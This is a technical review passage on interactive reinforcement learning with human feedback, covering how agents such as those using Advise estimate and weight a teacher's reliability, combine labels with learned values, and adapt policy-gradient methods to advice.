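Dagenais and David tested the method on a 12×12 Frozen Lake in which a fifth of the squares were holes. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and had 10,000 attempts of at most 100 steps each. It learned by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the action probabilities directly instead of estimating Q-values. The advice came from a program that rated every square, a program that rated only the holes and the goal (20% of the squares), or one of the two researchers, who knew the whole map and rated 10% or 5% of it.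 The researchers set the uncertainty themselves, at five levels, and averaged 30 runs for each combination.

Without advice, the agent reached the goal 698 times on average. With advice, the averages were:

| Uncertainty | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
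| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The most striking result, in the last column, is that ratings for about seven squares, given once with full certainty, raised the number of successes more than elevenfold. Dagenais and David had tuned the learning settings in favor of the unadvised agent, so the comparison isn't biased against it.

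The task suits early advice unusually well. An agent that moved at random reached the goal 0.033 times per run, or once in all 30 runs. Since falling into a hole carries no penalty, a learner gets no information until it reaches the goal. The average of 698 probably comes from a few runs in which the learner found the goal by luck, while in most it never did. In a game like Pac-Man, where every pellet earns points, the same advice would help less.

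Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain guidance helps. Up to an uncertainty of 0.4, every kind of advice beat no advice by a statistically significant margin. At 0.6 and above, none of the differences from the unadvised agent was significant, not even 5,094 against 698, which suggests that results varied widely from run to run. At 0.8, advice from the program that rated only holes and the goal did worse than no advice.

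They also recommend that uncertain advisers give less advice, because at high uncertainty the results with the person's ratings for 10% and 5% of the squares didn't differ significantly. This is weak support, since results this variable could easily have hidden a real benefit from the extra ratings, and 3,489 is still well above 2,247 at an uncertainty of 0.6.

A more basic limitation is that the advisers knew the map. Raising the uncertainty made the agent give their ratings less weight, but it didn't make the ratings less accurate. The table therefore shows what an agent loses by distrusting good advice, and the numbers might be very different with an adviser who was wrong about where the holes are. The risk from bad advice would be greatest at zero uncertainty, because a single −2 then reduces a move's probability to zero under the fusion rule, so the agent would never try the move and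 discover that the adviser was wrong.

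## How reliable is the teacher? Assuming it and estimating it

Advise needs a value for C, the teacher's assumed consistency, before it receives the first label. This value can differ from the teacher's true consistency. Griffith and colleagues could set it correctly because they had programmed the teacher. Cederborg and colleagues, whose teachers were people, assumed 0.7.

### What a wrong assumption costs

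To test how much the assumed C matters, Griffith and colleagues simulated a teacher with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8 and ran Advise with an assumed C of 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. They averaged 500 runs of 300 games each in Pac-Man and in Frogger. With an assumed C of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without a teacher, because it gave each label only about a seventh of the correct weight. But overestimating C as 1.0 made the agent learn faster in both games.

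The overestimate probably did no harm because labels were frequent. A teacher with C = 0.8 gets a single label wrong 20% of the time, but the chance that most labels for an action are wrong falls to 10% after three labels and 2% after nine. If labels are rare, the agent may never get the second or third. Suppose it assumes C = 0.99 and receives one mistaken "wrong" for north. North's odds fall by a factor of 99, so the agent hardly ever goes north again and has little chance to correct the error through further labels or rewards. Griffith and colleagues warn of this danger and recommend using the closest overestimate of the true value. That is sensible advice, but the designer must already know roughly what C is to follow it.

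More feedback doesn't make up for a bad teacher if the agent can't recognize one. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a simulated trainer gave advice, how consistent the advice was, and how obediently the learner followed it. More consistent advice made a large difference to the reward. More frequent advice made little difference, and it slightly reduced the reward when consistency was poor.

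### Why labels alone may not reveal C

An agent could try to work out C from the labels themselves. Suppose west has received eight "correct" labels and two "wrong" ones. Perhaps west is optimal and the teacher is right 80% of the time. But perhaps west is not optimal and the teacher is wrong 80% of the time. Both explanations give these labels the same probability. With even prior odds, the likelihood of C after u "correct" and v "wrong" labels is proportional to

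C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u

Replacing C by 1 − C swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged, so the labels can show how far C is from 0.5 but not whether it is above or below. Estimating that distance requires repeated labels for the same action. The first label for an action is "correct" with probability 0.5 whatever C is, so if each action is labeled only once, the labels carry no information about C, however many there are.

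Assuming that only one action is optimal can help distinguish a reliable teacher from one who is usually wrong. If the teacher calls north "correct" and each of the other three moves "wrong", these labels are about six times as probable with C = 0.8 as with C = 0.2, because a teacher who was usually wrong would tend to praise three moves and criticize one. With only two actions, the ambiguity remains. The assumption can also favor the wrong estimate when the agent tries only one move. Five "correct" labels for north, with none for the other moves, are three times as probable with C = 0.2 as with C = 0.8, since any given move has only a one-in-four chance of being the best. An agent that has learned to make mostly good moves could therefore conclude from the praise that its teacher is unreliable.

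A simpler solution is to assume that C is above 0.5. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) shows both the strength and the limit of this assumption. When the teacher commented at every step, an agent learning from labels alone mastered both test tasks as long as fewer than half the labels were wrong. At half or more, it failed. Failure at exactly half is unavoidable, but above half the agent could have used the labels by reversing them. (*CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which trains neural networks to cope with noisy labels, stays within the same limit, at up to 40% wrong.)

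The remaining source of information is reward. If the agent learns from its own games that west is a good move, it can check the teacher's labels for west against that experience.

### Estimating C from the agent's own experience

Yamagata and colleagues estimate C with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for estimating a parameter when the data depend on something hidden, in this case whether the action is optimal. The agent starts from C = 0.5 and alternates between two calculations for each labeled state-action pair.

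In the first, it calculates the probability P₁ that the action is optimal, given the current estimate of C. The value-based policy π_R serves as the prior:

P₁ ∝ π_R(a) · C^Δ(a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

In the second, it updates C to the share of labels that it expects to be right. A "correct" is right if the action is optimal, and a "wrong" is right if it isn't:

C ← [ P₁ · u + (1 − P₁) · v ] / (u + v)

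The agent repeats both steps until C stops changing or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

In the junction example, north is the best move, but the agent gives west a probability of 0.6. A teacher with a true C of 0.8 labels west "wrong" four times and "correct" once, and doesn't label the other moves. The left half of the table shows the results for this case. The right half uses the same labels but supposes that the agent has already learned to prefer north and gives west a probability of only 0.1.

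| Round | Agent prefers west: P₁ for west | Estimated C | Agent prefers north: P₁ for west | Estimated C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Final | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.80 |

The same five labels give an estimate of 0.80 or 0.21 for the teacher's reliability, C, depending on the agent's initial belief that west is the right move. With the estimate of 0.21, the agent concludes that its teacher is usually wrong, treats the criticism as praise, and becomes almost certain that a wrong move is right. Because EM starts from C = 0.5, the outcome here depends only on whether the agent initially gives west more or less than an even chance.

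The estimate from a single pair is therefore unreliable, so Yamagata and colleagues average the estimates over the pairs the agent encounters as it plays. Each estimate is weighted by the sum of the absolute Q-values in that state multiplied by the number of labels there. Q-values start at zero and grow as rewards reach them, so an estimate from a state next to a win or a loss counts for much more than one from a junction that no reward has reached yet. The accumulated weight of past estimates shrinks by 2% at each update, so C can continue to change.

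This weighting reduces the problem in the table, although large Q-values don't always mean that the agent knows the best move. When Pac-Man is cornered by the ghost, all four moves may have large negative Q-values that are little help in identifying the least bad one. The weighting also requires Q-values that start at or near zero. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a better measure to later work.

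The tests used the small Pac-Man game with L = 0.2 and averaged 200 runs of 2,000 games. With one teacher, feedback was more useful the further C was from 0.5, in either direction. When the agent instead assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher, the wrong values severely damaged its performance.

### Several teachers at once

The same method extends to a group. The agent estimates a separate C for each teacher and multiplies their feedback policies together:

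π_F(a) ∝ product over teachers n of (Cₙ / (1 − Cₙ))^Δₙ(a)

This amounts to a weighted vote in which each label from teacher n has weight ln(Cₙ / (1 − Cₙ)). The weight is 2.2 for a teacher with Cₙ = 0.9 and −1.4 for one with Cₙ = 0.2.

Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight teachers with C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. The average estimate for each teacher converged to the true value, and the agent learned faster than both plain Q-learning and an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. Individual estimates matter so much in this group because the teachers are right only 55% of the time on average, so an unweighted vote is close to noise. Once the agent knows each teacher's C, an average label from the group provides about as much evidence as a label from a teacher with C = 0.75.

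Multiplying the policies assumes that the teachers make their mistakes independently. If all eight misunderstand how the ghost moves, the agent counts the same mistake eight times. A ninth teacher who understood the ghost would disagree with them and might seem unreliable.

Work on pairwise preferences shows how far a majority can mislead an agent. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a reward function from several experts who each compare stretches of behaviour. Each expert has a trust value, which is positive for a reliable expert, near zero for a random one and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse behaviour. The ambiguity about C appears here too, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only ambiguity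 that matters for behaviour, once the scale of trust is fixed and the experts' comparisons overlap enough.

Their algorithm starts with equal trust in all experts and a reward of zero everywhere, so the majority determines the first step. It recovered the right reward in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, but never with one reliable expert and three adversaries. A larger test covered all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, random and adversarial experts. The algorithm succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries, did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and learned the reversed reward when adversaries were in the majority.

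An agent using Advise has an advantage over this algorithm because it also receives reward from the environment. In the tests by Yamagata and colleagues, a lone teacher at C = 0.2 was automatically the majority, but the agent still learned that this teacher was usually wrong.

Other methods for groups keep a similar record for each person. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) uses subjective logic to give each trainer a trust score and an uncertainty, which starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Unlike policy shaping, it combines the trainers' feedback into a reward. These records require the agent to know who gave each label, which public datasets often omit. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used each annotation's position in the data in place of the annotator's identity and still reported gains. A group may also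 help just by sharing the work. In additional experiments by Dagenais and David, two people who cooperated and each rated fewer squares did about as well as a single adviser.

### Starting from trust

The EM method starts at C = 0.5, where labels have no weight. Erskine and colleagues replaced EM with variational inference, which estimates a probability distribution for each teacher's C instead of a single number. This lets the designer set a prior for how reliable each teacher is.

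The prior is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters work like counts of right and wrong labels already seen. The appendix lists 90 and 10 for every teacher, so the agent starts as if each teacher had already given 100 labels, 90 of them right. The prior's mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is only 0.03.

The calculation is iterative. The agent starts by taking π_R as the probability that each action is optimal. For each teacher, it uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of right labels, r, and wrong labels, w, over all states and actions. The teacher's distribution becomes a beta distribution with parameters 90 + r and 10 + w. The agent then weights the teacher's labels by the average of ln C minus the average of ln(1 − C) under this distribution. It combines the weighted labels with π_R to recalculate the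 probability that each action is optimal, and uses the new probabilities to count the labels again. When the probabilities settle, the agent uses them to choose its actions at random.

The agent again starts by giving west a probability of 0.6, but with this prior, the five labels at the junction leave its estimate of C close to 0.90 and lower west's probability to about 0.002. The agent has reached the right conclusion without any further experience of reward. However, it would have been just as confident, and wrong, if the labels had come from a teacher with C = 0.2 in a state where west was the best move.

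The prior is also slow to change. Even if the agent could tell exactly which labels were right, it would need 200 labels from a teacher whose true C is 0.3 before its estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.5. Until then, it would count every label in the wrong direction. Erskine and colleagues included such a teacher in their main experiments, alongside three with C values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The prior suits the teachers at 0.9 and 0.8 but is far too high for the other two.

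Before those experiments, they tested the estimation on its own in Pac-Man, over 50 runs of 1,000 games. One agent always assumed C = 0.8 and the other estimated C. The true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The estimating agent did well at all four values, while the fixed agent did poorly whenever the true value wasn't 0.8. The best result came from the fixed agent when C was 0.8. Erskine and colleagues conclude that if the designer knows a teacher's consistency, using it directly is better than estimating it.

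An overestimate helped in the experiments of Griffith and colleagues because their teacher was right four times out of five, so strong trust in the labels was usually justified. The result is poor at a true value of 0.6 because two labels in five are wrong, and an agent that assumes 0.8 gives each label more than three times the weight it deserves. At 0.4 and 0.2, most labels are wrong but the agent still treats them as mostly right, so more labels only make it more certain of bad moves.

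### When a good teacher looks bad

Both methods estimate the teacher's reliability partly from the agent's own value estimates, but the agent needs a teacher because those estimates are poor at first. If the agent misjudges a good teacher early on, it may reverse the teacher's labels, play worse, and then gather most of its experience from the moves it wrongly prefers.

Hosseini and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such a loop can occur. They repeated their simulations with a reward model that began with large random values instead of zeros. With three reliable experts, one random expert and no adversary, the learned reward matched the true one in only 18% of runs, compared with 100% when the values began at zero. The first updates favored whichever experts happened to agree with the random starting values. Smaller random values did little damage. At about the size a neural network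 normally starts with, the algorithm still succeeded in at least 92% of runs for every mixture with a reliable majority.

Their agent had no other source of reward to correct it. In the Pac-Man experiments, the agent received a reward or penalty at every step, and the average estimates of C did converge to the true values. But averages can hide individual runs that went wrong, and a game with 25 squares gives quick feedback on mistakes.

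When reward is rare, the agent depends more on its prior trust in its teachers. Erskine and colleagues tested four versions of Frozen Lake in which plain Q-learning hardly ever succeeded, scoring between −0.01 and 0.24 (area under the learning curve). With labels from the four simulated teachers, even on randomly chosen actions, the score rose to between 19 and 38. Before its first successes, the agent had almost no rewards with which to check its teachers, so it must have relied mainly on its initial trust in them and on three of the four being usually right. An agent that started at C = 0.5 would have had much less to guide it.

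A low estimate of C can also result from a faulty reward function, even when the teacher is reliable. If the designer forgot to penalize Pac-Man for some dangerous habit, a careful teacher who criticized it would look inconsistent. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that the people running a system could use the estimates to find unreliable trainers or faults in the reward function. A low estimate can warn them of a problem, but it doesn't show which of the two caused it.

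### Teachers who are wrong only in some states

A single value of C per teacher can't describe someone who understands most of a task but consistently misunderstands one part. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give the example of a person who doesn't know the limits of a robot arm's joints. This teacher's advice is good until the arm gets close to those limits.

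The REPaIR algorithm estimates trust separately for each state-action pair, using the total reward of whole episodes instead of Q-values. For each label on a pair, the agent remembers the best episode in which the pair received that label, and places the episode's total on a scale from 0 (the lowest of these totals) to 1 (the highest). The trust in a "correct" label is this number, and the trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus it. The agent keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest. In the policy shaping experiments, the thresholds were 0.35 for keeping a label and 0.05 for reversing it. For example, if the best episode for west scored 0.8 on this scale, the agent keeps a "correct" for west and discards a "wrong", which has a trust of only 0.2.

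The reasoning is that an action can't be disastrous if it has been part of a good episode. Such an action can still be a mistake. A detour early in a winning game scores almost as well as the direct route, so the agent would keep mistaken praise for the detour and might throw out deserved criticism of it. The method also depends on a correct reward function, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues emphasize.

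They tested it on a simulated task in which an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The teacher was right in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong in the others. They ran policy shaping with REPaIR at C = 0.8 and compared it with ordinary policy shaping at ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.99:

| States with correct feedback | Settings of C that REPaIR beat | No significant difference | Settings that beat REPaIR |
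|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues conclude that REPaIR matches or improves the expected result when the quality of the feedback is unknown. The comparison favors REPaIR because five of the ten settings are below 0.5, which makes the agent reverse every label. Few designers would choose such a setting for a teacher they expected to be helpful. When 40% of the feedback was correct, REPaIR beat all ten settings, but the paper reports an advantage over plain Q-learning only at 60% and above, so at 40% the agent could have done about as well by ignoring the feedback.

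REPaIR was also tested on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The teacher was a vision system that approved whenever the gripper moved closer to the cup, but the gripper completely hid the cup in a quarter of the states. REPaIR had the highest average score, 1,788 compared with 1,680 for ordinary policy shaping at C = 0.8, but with five runs of each method the differences were far from statistically significant (p = 0.44).

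*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) adapted the idea to action advice. The simulated teacher gave good advice in all but one square of a small grid. The agent checked whether the advice for a square was consistent over time and whether following it had led to good episodes. When the teacher gave varying bad advice in the problem square, the agent learned significantly faster than one that trusted its teacher equally in every state and less over time. When the teacher always gave the same bad advice there, the checks brought no visible benefit. Repeated advice looks consistent, and the agent can't discover that it is bad until it has tried something better.

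Scherf and colleagues therefore added two signs of the teacher's hesitation, response time and facial movement. This solved the problem in the simulation, but they had programmed the teacher to look uncertain in 95% of the cases where its advice was wrong. A person with a firm but mistaken belief would show no hesitation.

More recent studies that let reliability vary mostly come from reward learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, which in some models varies with the type of context. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues (2025) learn a level of expertise that depends on the state, but they assume it is never negative and use trusted data to select the final model. *R²LR* (2026), which concerns image editing, estimates case by case whether an AI annotator's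 scores are reliable. It also uses EM, but it holds human labels for some of the images fixed, so the estimates don't depend entirely on the system's own guesses. A Pac-Man agent could do something similar by testing its teacher on moves right next to a win or a loss, where the agent's own values become reliable first. However, a teacher might do well on those moves and still be wrong about the junction.

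The number of labels limits how many separate values of C an agent can estimate. To estimate a C of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, the agent needs 16 labels whose correctness it can check. Doing this separately for all 33,360 states in the larger Frogger game would take more than 530,000 labels, or about 148 hours of feedback at one label per second.

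## Combining the feedback model with learned values

Once the agent has a value for C, it has two sets of probabilities for the junction: the value-based policy π_R, from its own games, and the feedback policy π_F, from the teacher's labels. Griffith and colleagues combine them by multiplying the two probabilities of each action:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

The agent divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1, then picks its next move at random with these probabilities. With C = 0.8 and the second Advise formula, the junction looks like this:

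| Labels so far | North | West | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π_R alone) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One "correct" for north | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Two "correct" for north | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| One "wrong" for west | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| One "correct" for north, one "wrong" for west | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

One "correct" label for north triples its probability, but west remains more likely. A second makes north clearly the most likely move. A single "wrong" label for west makes east the most likely move. The label doesn't indicate which of the other three moves is best, so the agent relies on what it learned from its own games, which favors east.

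Averaging the two policies would work worse than multiplying them. When the teacher has given no labels, π_F is 0.25 for every move. Averaging would then lower the probability of west from 0.60 to 0.43 and raise that of north to 0.18, while multiplying would leave the agent's policy unchanged because it scales every move equally.

### When multiplying is justified

The product is correct only if labels and rewards are independent evidence once we know which action is best, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The two can still be correlated overall. If north is the best action, for example, it will tend to earn both praise and high rewards.

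Griffith and colleagues take the rule from *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note on classifying stars and quasars. The note explains this kind of independence with two students who sit different exams the morning after a late rugby match. If one does badly, the other probably did too, because the first result suggests that they both went to the match. But if an examiner already knows that they went, one student's grade gives no further information about the other's. In the junction example, which move is best corresponds to whether the students went to the match.

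Simulated teachers satisfy the premise by design, because their labels come from a policy computed beforehand plus random errors, but a person watching live may not. Suppose Pac-Man goes west, the ghost happens to turn away, and Pac-Man wins. The win raises the Q-value of west, and the teacher, impressed by the result, calls west "correct". The agent then treats one lucky turn as two independent pieces of evidence. The volunteers in Cederborg and colleagues' study couldn't be swayed by the results of the agent's own games, because they had labeled recorded games before the agent started to learn.

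Labels also influence which moves the agent tries, but this alone doesn't break the premise for Q-learning. It changes how much experience the agent gathers about each move, but not the rewards that follow it.

### Counting a prior twice

Even when the premise holds, the plain product leaves out a term. Bayes' rule gives

P(optimal | labels, experience) ∝ P(labels | optimal) · P(experience | optimal) · P(optimal)

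Each of the first two terms can be rewritten with Bayes' rule. For example, P(labels | optimal) is proportional to P(optimal | labels) / P(optimal). Substituting both gives the exact form:

P(optimal | labels, experience) ∝ P(optimal | labels) · P(optimal | experience) / P(optimal)

The division is necessary because each of the two probabilities already includes the prior. Bailer-Jones and Smith's general rule is to divide by the prior once for every source after the first. Griffith and colleagues cite them but omit the division. This doesn't affect the results of their experiments, where every action starts out equally likely to be the best, so dividing by the prior would scale every action's probability by the same factor.

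Leaving out the division by the prior matters when the prior is uneven. Suppose a designer believes that west is the best move with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2, and builds this belief into both π_R and π_F. Before any games or labels, the normalized product gives west 0.57 and each of the others 0.14. The odds of west over north have risen from 2 to 4 without any evidence. Dividing by the prior restores 0.4 and 0.2.

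The division also matters if the agent asks a yes-or-no question about one action at a time, such as "is north optimal?", as Erskine and colleagues do when they choose which actions to show the teacher. With four moves, the prior odds that north is optimal are 1 to 3 rather than even. After one "correct", the labels alone put the odds at 4 to 3, and experience alone puts them at 1 to 9. Multiplying these and dividing by the prior odds gives 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, which agrees with the table. Without the division, the probability would be 0.13.

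### The agent's own policy as the prior

When the agent of Erskine and colleagues chooses its moves, it uses a different reading of the same rule. The value-based policy is what the agent believed before the teacher spoke, and the labels are new evidence that updates this belief. For a single teacher with a known C, this gives

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) · (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a)

The labels enter as a likelihood, which contains no prior, so no division is needed. The numbers are the same as in the table above.

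Under this reading, a designer who has already used π_R as the prior inside the feedback model might mistakenly multiply by π_R again, because the original rule seems to require it. West would then start at 0.86 instead of 0.60, and one "correct" would raise north only to 0.09 instead of 0.31.

Both readings also require π_R to estimate the probability that each action is the best. Erskine and colleagues use Boltzmann exploration, which gives the same π_R after one visit as after a thousand if the Q-values are the same. Their agent chooses its questions using a second estimate that does account for the number of visits. It places a normal distribution around each Q-value, with a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and calculates how likely each action is to have the highest value. An agent could also use these probabilities to choose its moves, which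 would fit the Bayesian argument better.

### Equal weight for unequal sources

A reviewer of the 2013 paper objected that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight, even if one is less reliable, and suggested using C to decide how much to trust the teacher. Griffith and colleagues replied that the formula already does this. C determines how far π_F departs from equal probabilities, and the agent's uncertainty about its Q-values does the same for π_R. If C is close to 0.5, the combined policy is almost the same as π_R.

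The reply describes the rule correctly. At C = 0.55, one "correct" raises the probability of north only from 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.31 at C = 0.8. But the defense assumes that each source's probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty. The product does not discount an overconfident source, and either source can be overconfident, because the agent may assume too high a value for C or its own value estimates may become too certain too soon.

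### When the agent is too sure of its own values

Bayesian Q-learning is prone to this second fault. Dearden and colleagues treat the values of states and actions as independent, though they acknowledge that this assumption is likely false. The agent estimates the value of going west partly from the value of the next square. If it goes west ten times, all ten updates may rely on the same poor guess about that square, but the agent counts them as ten separate observations, so its distribution for west narrows too quickly.

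Suppose π_R gives west a probability of 0.98 after a few lucky games, east 0.01, and north and south 0.005 each. The agent now tries north about once in 200 visits, so the teacher rarely has a chance to praise it. Most of the correction has to come from criticism of west. With C = 0.8 and L = 0.5, each trip west adds about 0.3 net "wrong" labels on average. Four net labels are enough to make north more likely than west, which takes about 13 visits. If the teacher comments on only 1% of moves, it takes nearly 700 visits.

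The sampling procedure can worsen this problem. If the agent draws 1,000 sets of Q-values and north never has the highest, its estimated probability is exactly zero. The product then stays at zero however often the teacher praises north.

Griffith and colleagues kept the product and corrected the learner instead. They added an exploration parameter, θ, from *Competing with Humans at Fantasy Football*, in which Matthews, Ramchurn and Chalkiadakis describe their program for picking football teams. In that program, θ sets the agent's initial uncertainty about an untried action. The initial standard deviation is roughly θ times the size of the expected return, so at θ = 0.5 an action with an expected return of 100 points starts with a standard deviation of about 50. A high θ makes the agent explore too much, and a low one makes it neglect new actions.

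The right value of θ varies greatly between tasks. Griffith and colleagues tuned it by hand to 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger. They present Advise as having the advantage that its only parameter, the assumed C, doesn't depend on the task. That is true of the feedback model, but the product also depends on a well-calibrated π_R, which required values of θ that differed by a factor of 5,000 between these two small games. The comparisons with other methods are still fair in this respect, since all of them used the same underlying learner.

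### What a label is worth in points

With Boltzmann exploration, the weight of a label can be expressed in the same units as reward. Substituting the Boltzmann formula for π_R gives

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) · (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a)

Since (C / (1 − C))^Δ equals exp(Δ · ln(C / (1 − C))), the two factors combine into one:

π(a) ∝ exp( [ Q(s, a) + τ · Δ(a) · ln(C / (1 − C)) ] / τ )

Multiplying by π_F therefore has the same effect on the agent's choice as adding τ · ln(C / (1 − C)) to the action's Q-value for each net "correct". The addition never enters the stored Q-value. (Action biasing, an older method, also adds a bonus at the moment of choice, but its designer has to set the size by hand.)

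| C | Value of one label at τ = 1.5 | Value of one label at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.27 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.08 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.30 | 22.0 |

At τ = 1.5, west leads north by 2.7 points at the junction. One label from a teacher with C = 0.8 is worth 2.08 points and two are worth 4.16, so north overtakes west only after the second label. At C = 0.7, a label is worth about 1.27 points, so north needs three.

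In Pac-Man, one label is equivalent to 1.27 points, slightly more than the penalty for one time step. The first win changes the learned value of the final move by the equivalent of about 20 labels, but the first resulting change to the move before it is equivalent to less than one. Labels therefore have the most influence far from wins and losses, where Q-learning is also slowest.

Raising the temperature τ to make the agent explore more also makes every label worth more points, even though the teacher hasn't become more reliable. Cederborg and colleagues chose τ = 1.5 by tuning Q-learning without any labels, so that choice incidentally set the weight of their volunteers' feedback. Erskine and colleagues used 1.5 in their grid games and 10 in a simulation of blood glucose control, where rewards are on a different scale.

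The 1.27 points apply only to the second Advise formula. Cederborg and colleagues used the first, with a prior of 0.5, under which praise can at most double an action's probability relative to an unlabeled one. The largest bonus is therefore 1.5 × ln 2, or 1.04 points, however many times the teacher says "correct". Praise could thus overcome an unlabeled action's lead of only about one time step. Criticism has no such limit, since the first "wrong" takes 0.77 points off an action and the deduction for each further one approaches 1.27.

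### Whether values or labels prevail in the long run

Advise keeps every label it receives. With C = 0.8, five mistaken "correct" labels for west still multiply the odds of choosing west over north by 1,024 after the teacher has left. Whether the agent recovers depends on how π_R changes.

Under Bayesian Q-learning, the agent's distributions narrow as it gathers experience, and π_R's odds in favor of north grow without a fixed limit as long as the agent keeps trying both moves. Once the odds exceed 1,024, as they eventually do, the labels no longer matter. This supports the claim by Griffith and colleagues that the agent's own learning takes over once feedback stops.

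With Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, π_R stops sharpening once the Q-values are accurate. Suppose the true value of north is 10 points higher than that of west. At τ = 1.5, the five labels are worth 10.4 points, so the agent continues to choose west more often than north (57% to 43%, ignoring the other moves) for as long as it plays. Lowering the temperature fixes this because it reduces how many points the labels are worth. At τ = 1 they are worth 6.9 points, and west's share falls to 4%. At τ = 0.5 the agent almost never goes west.

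If the teacher keeps repeating the mistake, the labels accumulate and, at a fixed temperature, must eventually outweigh any fixed difference in value. Under Bayesian Q-learning, the evidence from rewards grows too, and the outcome depends on which kind of evidence grows faster. The teacher has an advantage because an agent that mostly goes west learns little about north.

Even so, a mistaken label doesn't necessarily ruin what the agent has learned. If C is strictly between 0 and 1 and π_R gives every action a nonzero probability, so does the product. Q-learning can therefore still reach the true values under its usual conditions, although it learns slowly about actions that the labels discourage. The designer can then remove the labels and let the agent act on its Q-values alone. For this reason, some later systems that use neural networks gradually reduce the influence of feedback.

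*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) shows how sensitive the product of the agent's policy and the advice is to leftover exploration. In its example, there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The agent has learned to choose the good action but still explores the bad one 0.1% of the time, and bad advice favors the bad action by 99 to 1. The product gives the bad action a probability of about 9%. If the agent's own policy gave the bad action a probability of exactly zero, the advice would have no effect.

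### Why the product suits Q-learning

Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent does there. The update is the same whether Pac-Man went north because of its Q-values, a label or chance. The agent can therefore change how it chooses actions without changing how it learns from them.

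This separation causes a problem if the teacher's influence is permanent. Plisnier and colleagues describe a task with two states. In the first, the agent can take 1 point or move on to the second, where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10. Bad advice always forces the losing action. Q-learning still values the second state at 10, because that is what the best action there would earn, so the agent keeps moving there and losing 10 points. SARSA, a related method that updates from the action the agent takes next, learns to accept the 1 point.

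Advise never forces an action when C is below 1, but strong labels can come close to forcing one. If mistaken labels keep sending Pac-Man west from the junction, Q-learning still values the squares leading there as if Pac-Man would go north. Pac-Man may then head for the junction, where he will probably make the wrong move.

### Policy-gradient methods

Many modern agents use policy-gradient methods instead of Q-values. After each game, the agent makes the actions it took more or less likely, depending on the return that followed. In the basic form of the method, the agent must draw its actions from exactly the policy it is training. In tests by Plisnier and colleagues, even PPO, a more robust policy-gradient method, failed to converge when outside instructions overrode a small share of the agent's actions.

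For example, suppose that the policy in training gives north a probability of 0.1, west 0.6, and the other two moves 0.2 and 0.1, and that every move at the junction leads to the same return of 100, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If it draws moves from its own policy, the updates cancel out on average. But if one "correct" for north makes it choose north 31% of the time and west 46%, the average update to north's score is proportional to 100 × (0.31 − 0.10) = 21, and the update to west's is proportional to 100 × (0.46 − 0.60) = −14. The agent learns to prefer north only because it went there more often than its policy implied. If every return were −100, the agent would learn to avoid north after the same label.

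Directed Policy Gradient, by Plisnier and colleagues, solves this by making the product part of the policy being trained. It multiplies the probabilities from the agent's neural network by the advice and rescales them. The agent then uses this combined policy both to draw its action and to calculate the update. In the example, the push on north becomes 100 × (0.31 − 0.31) = 0, so the label still affects the choice but no longer distorts the learning.

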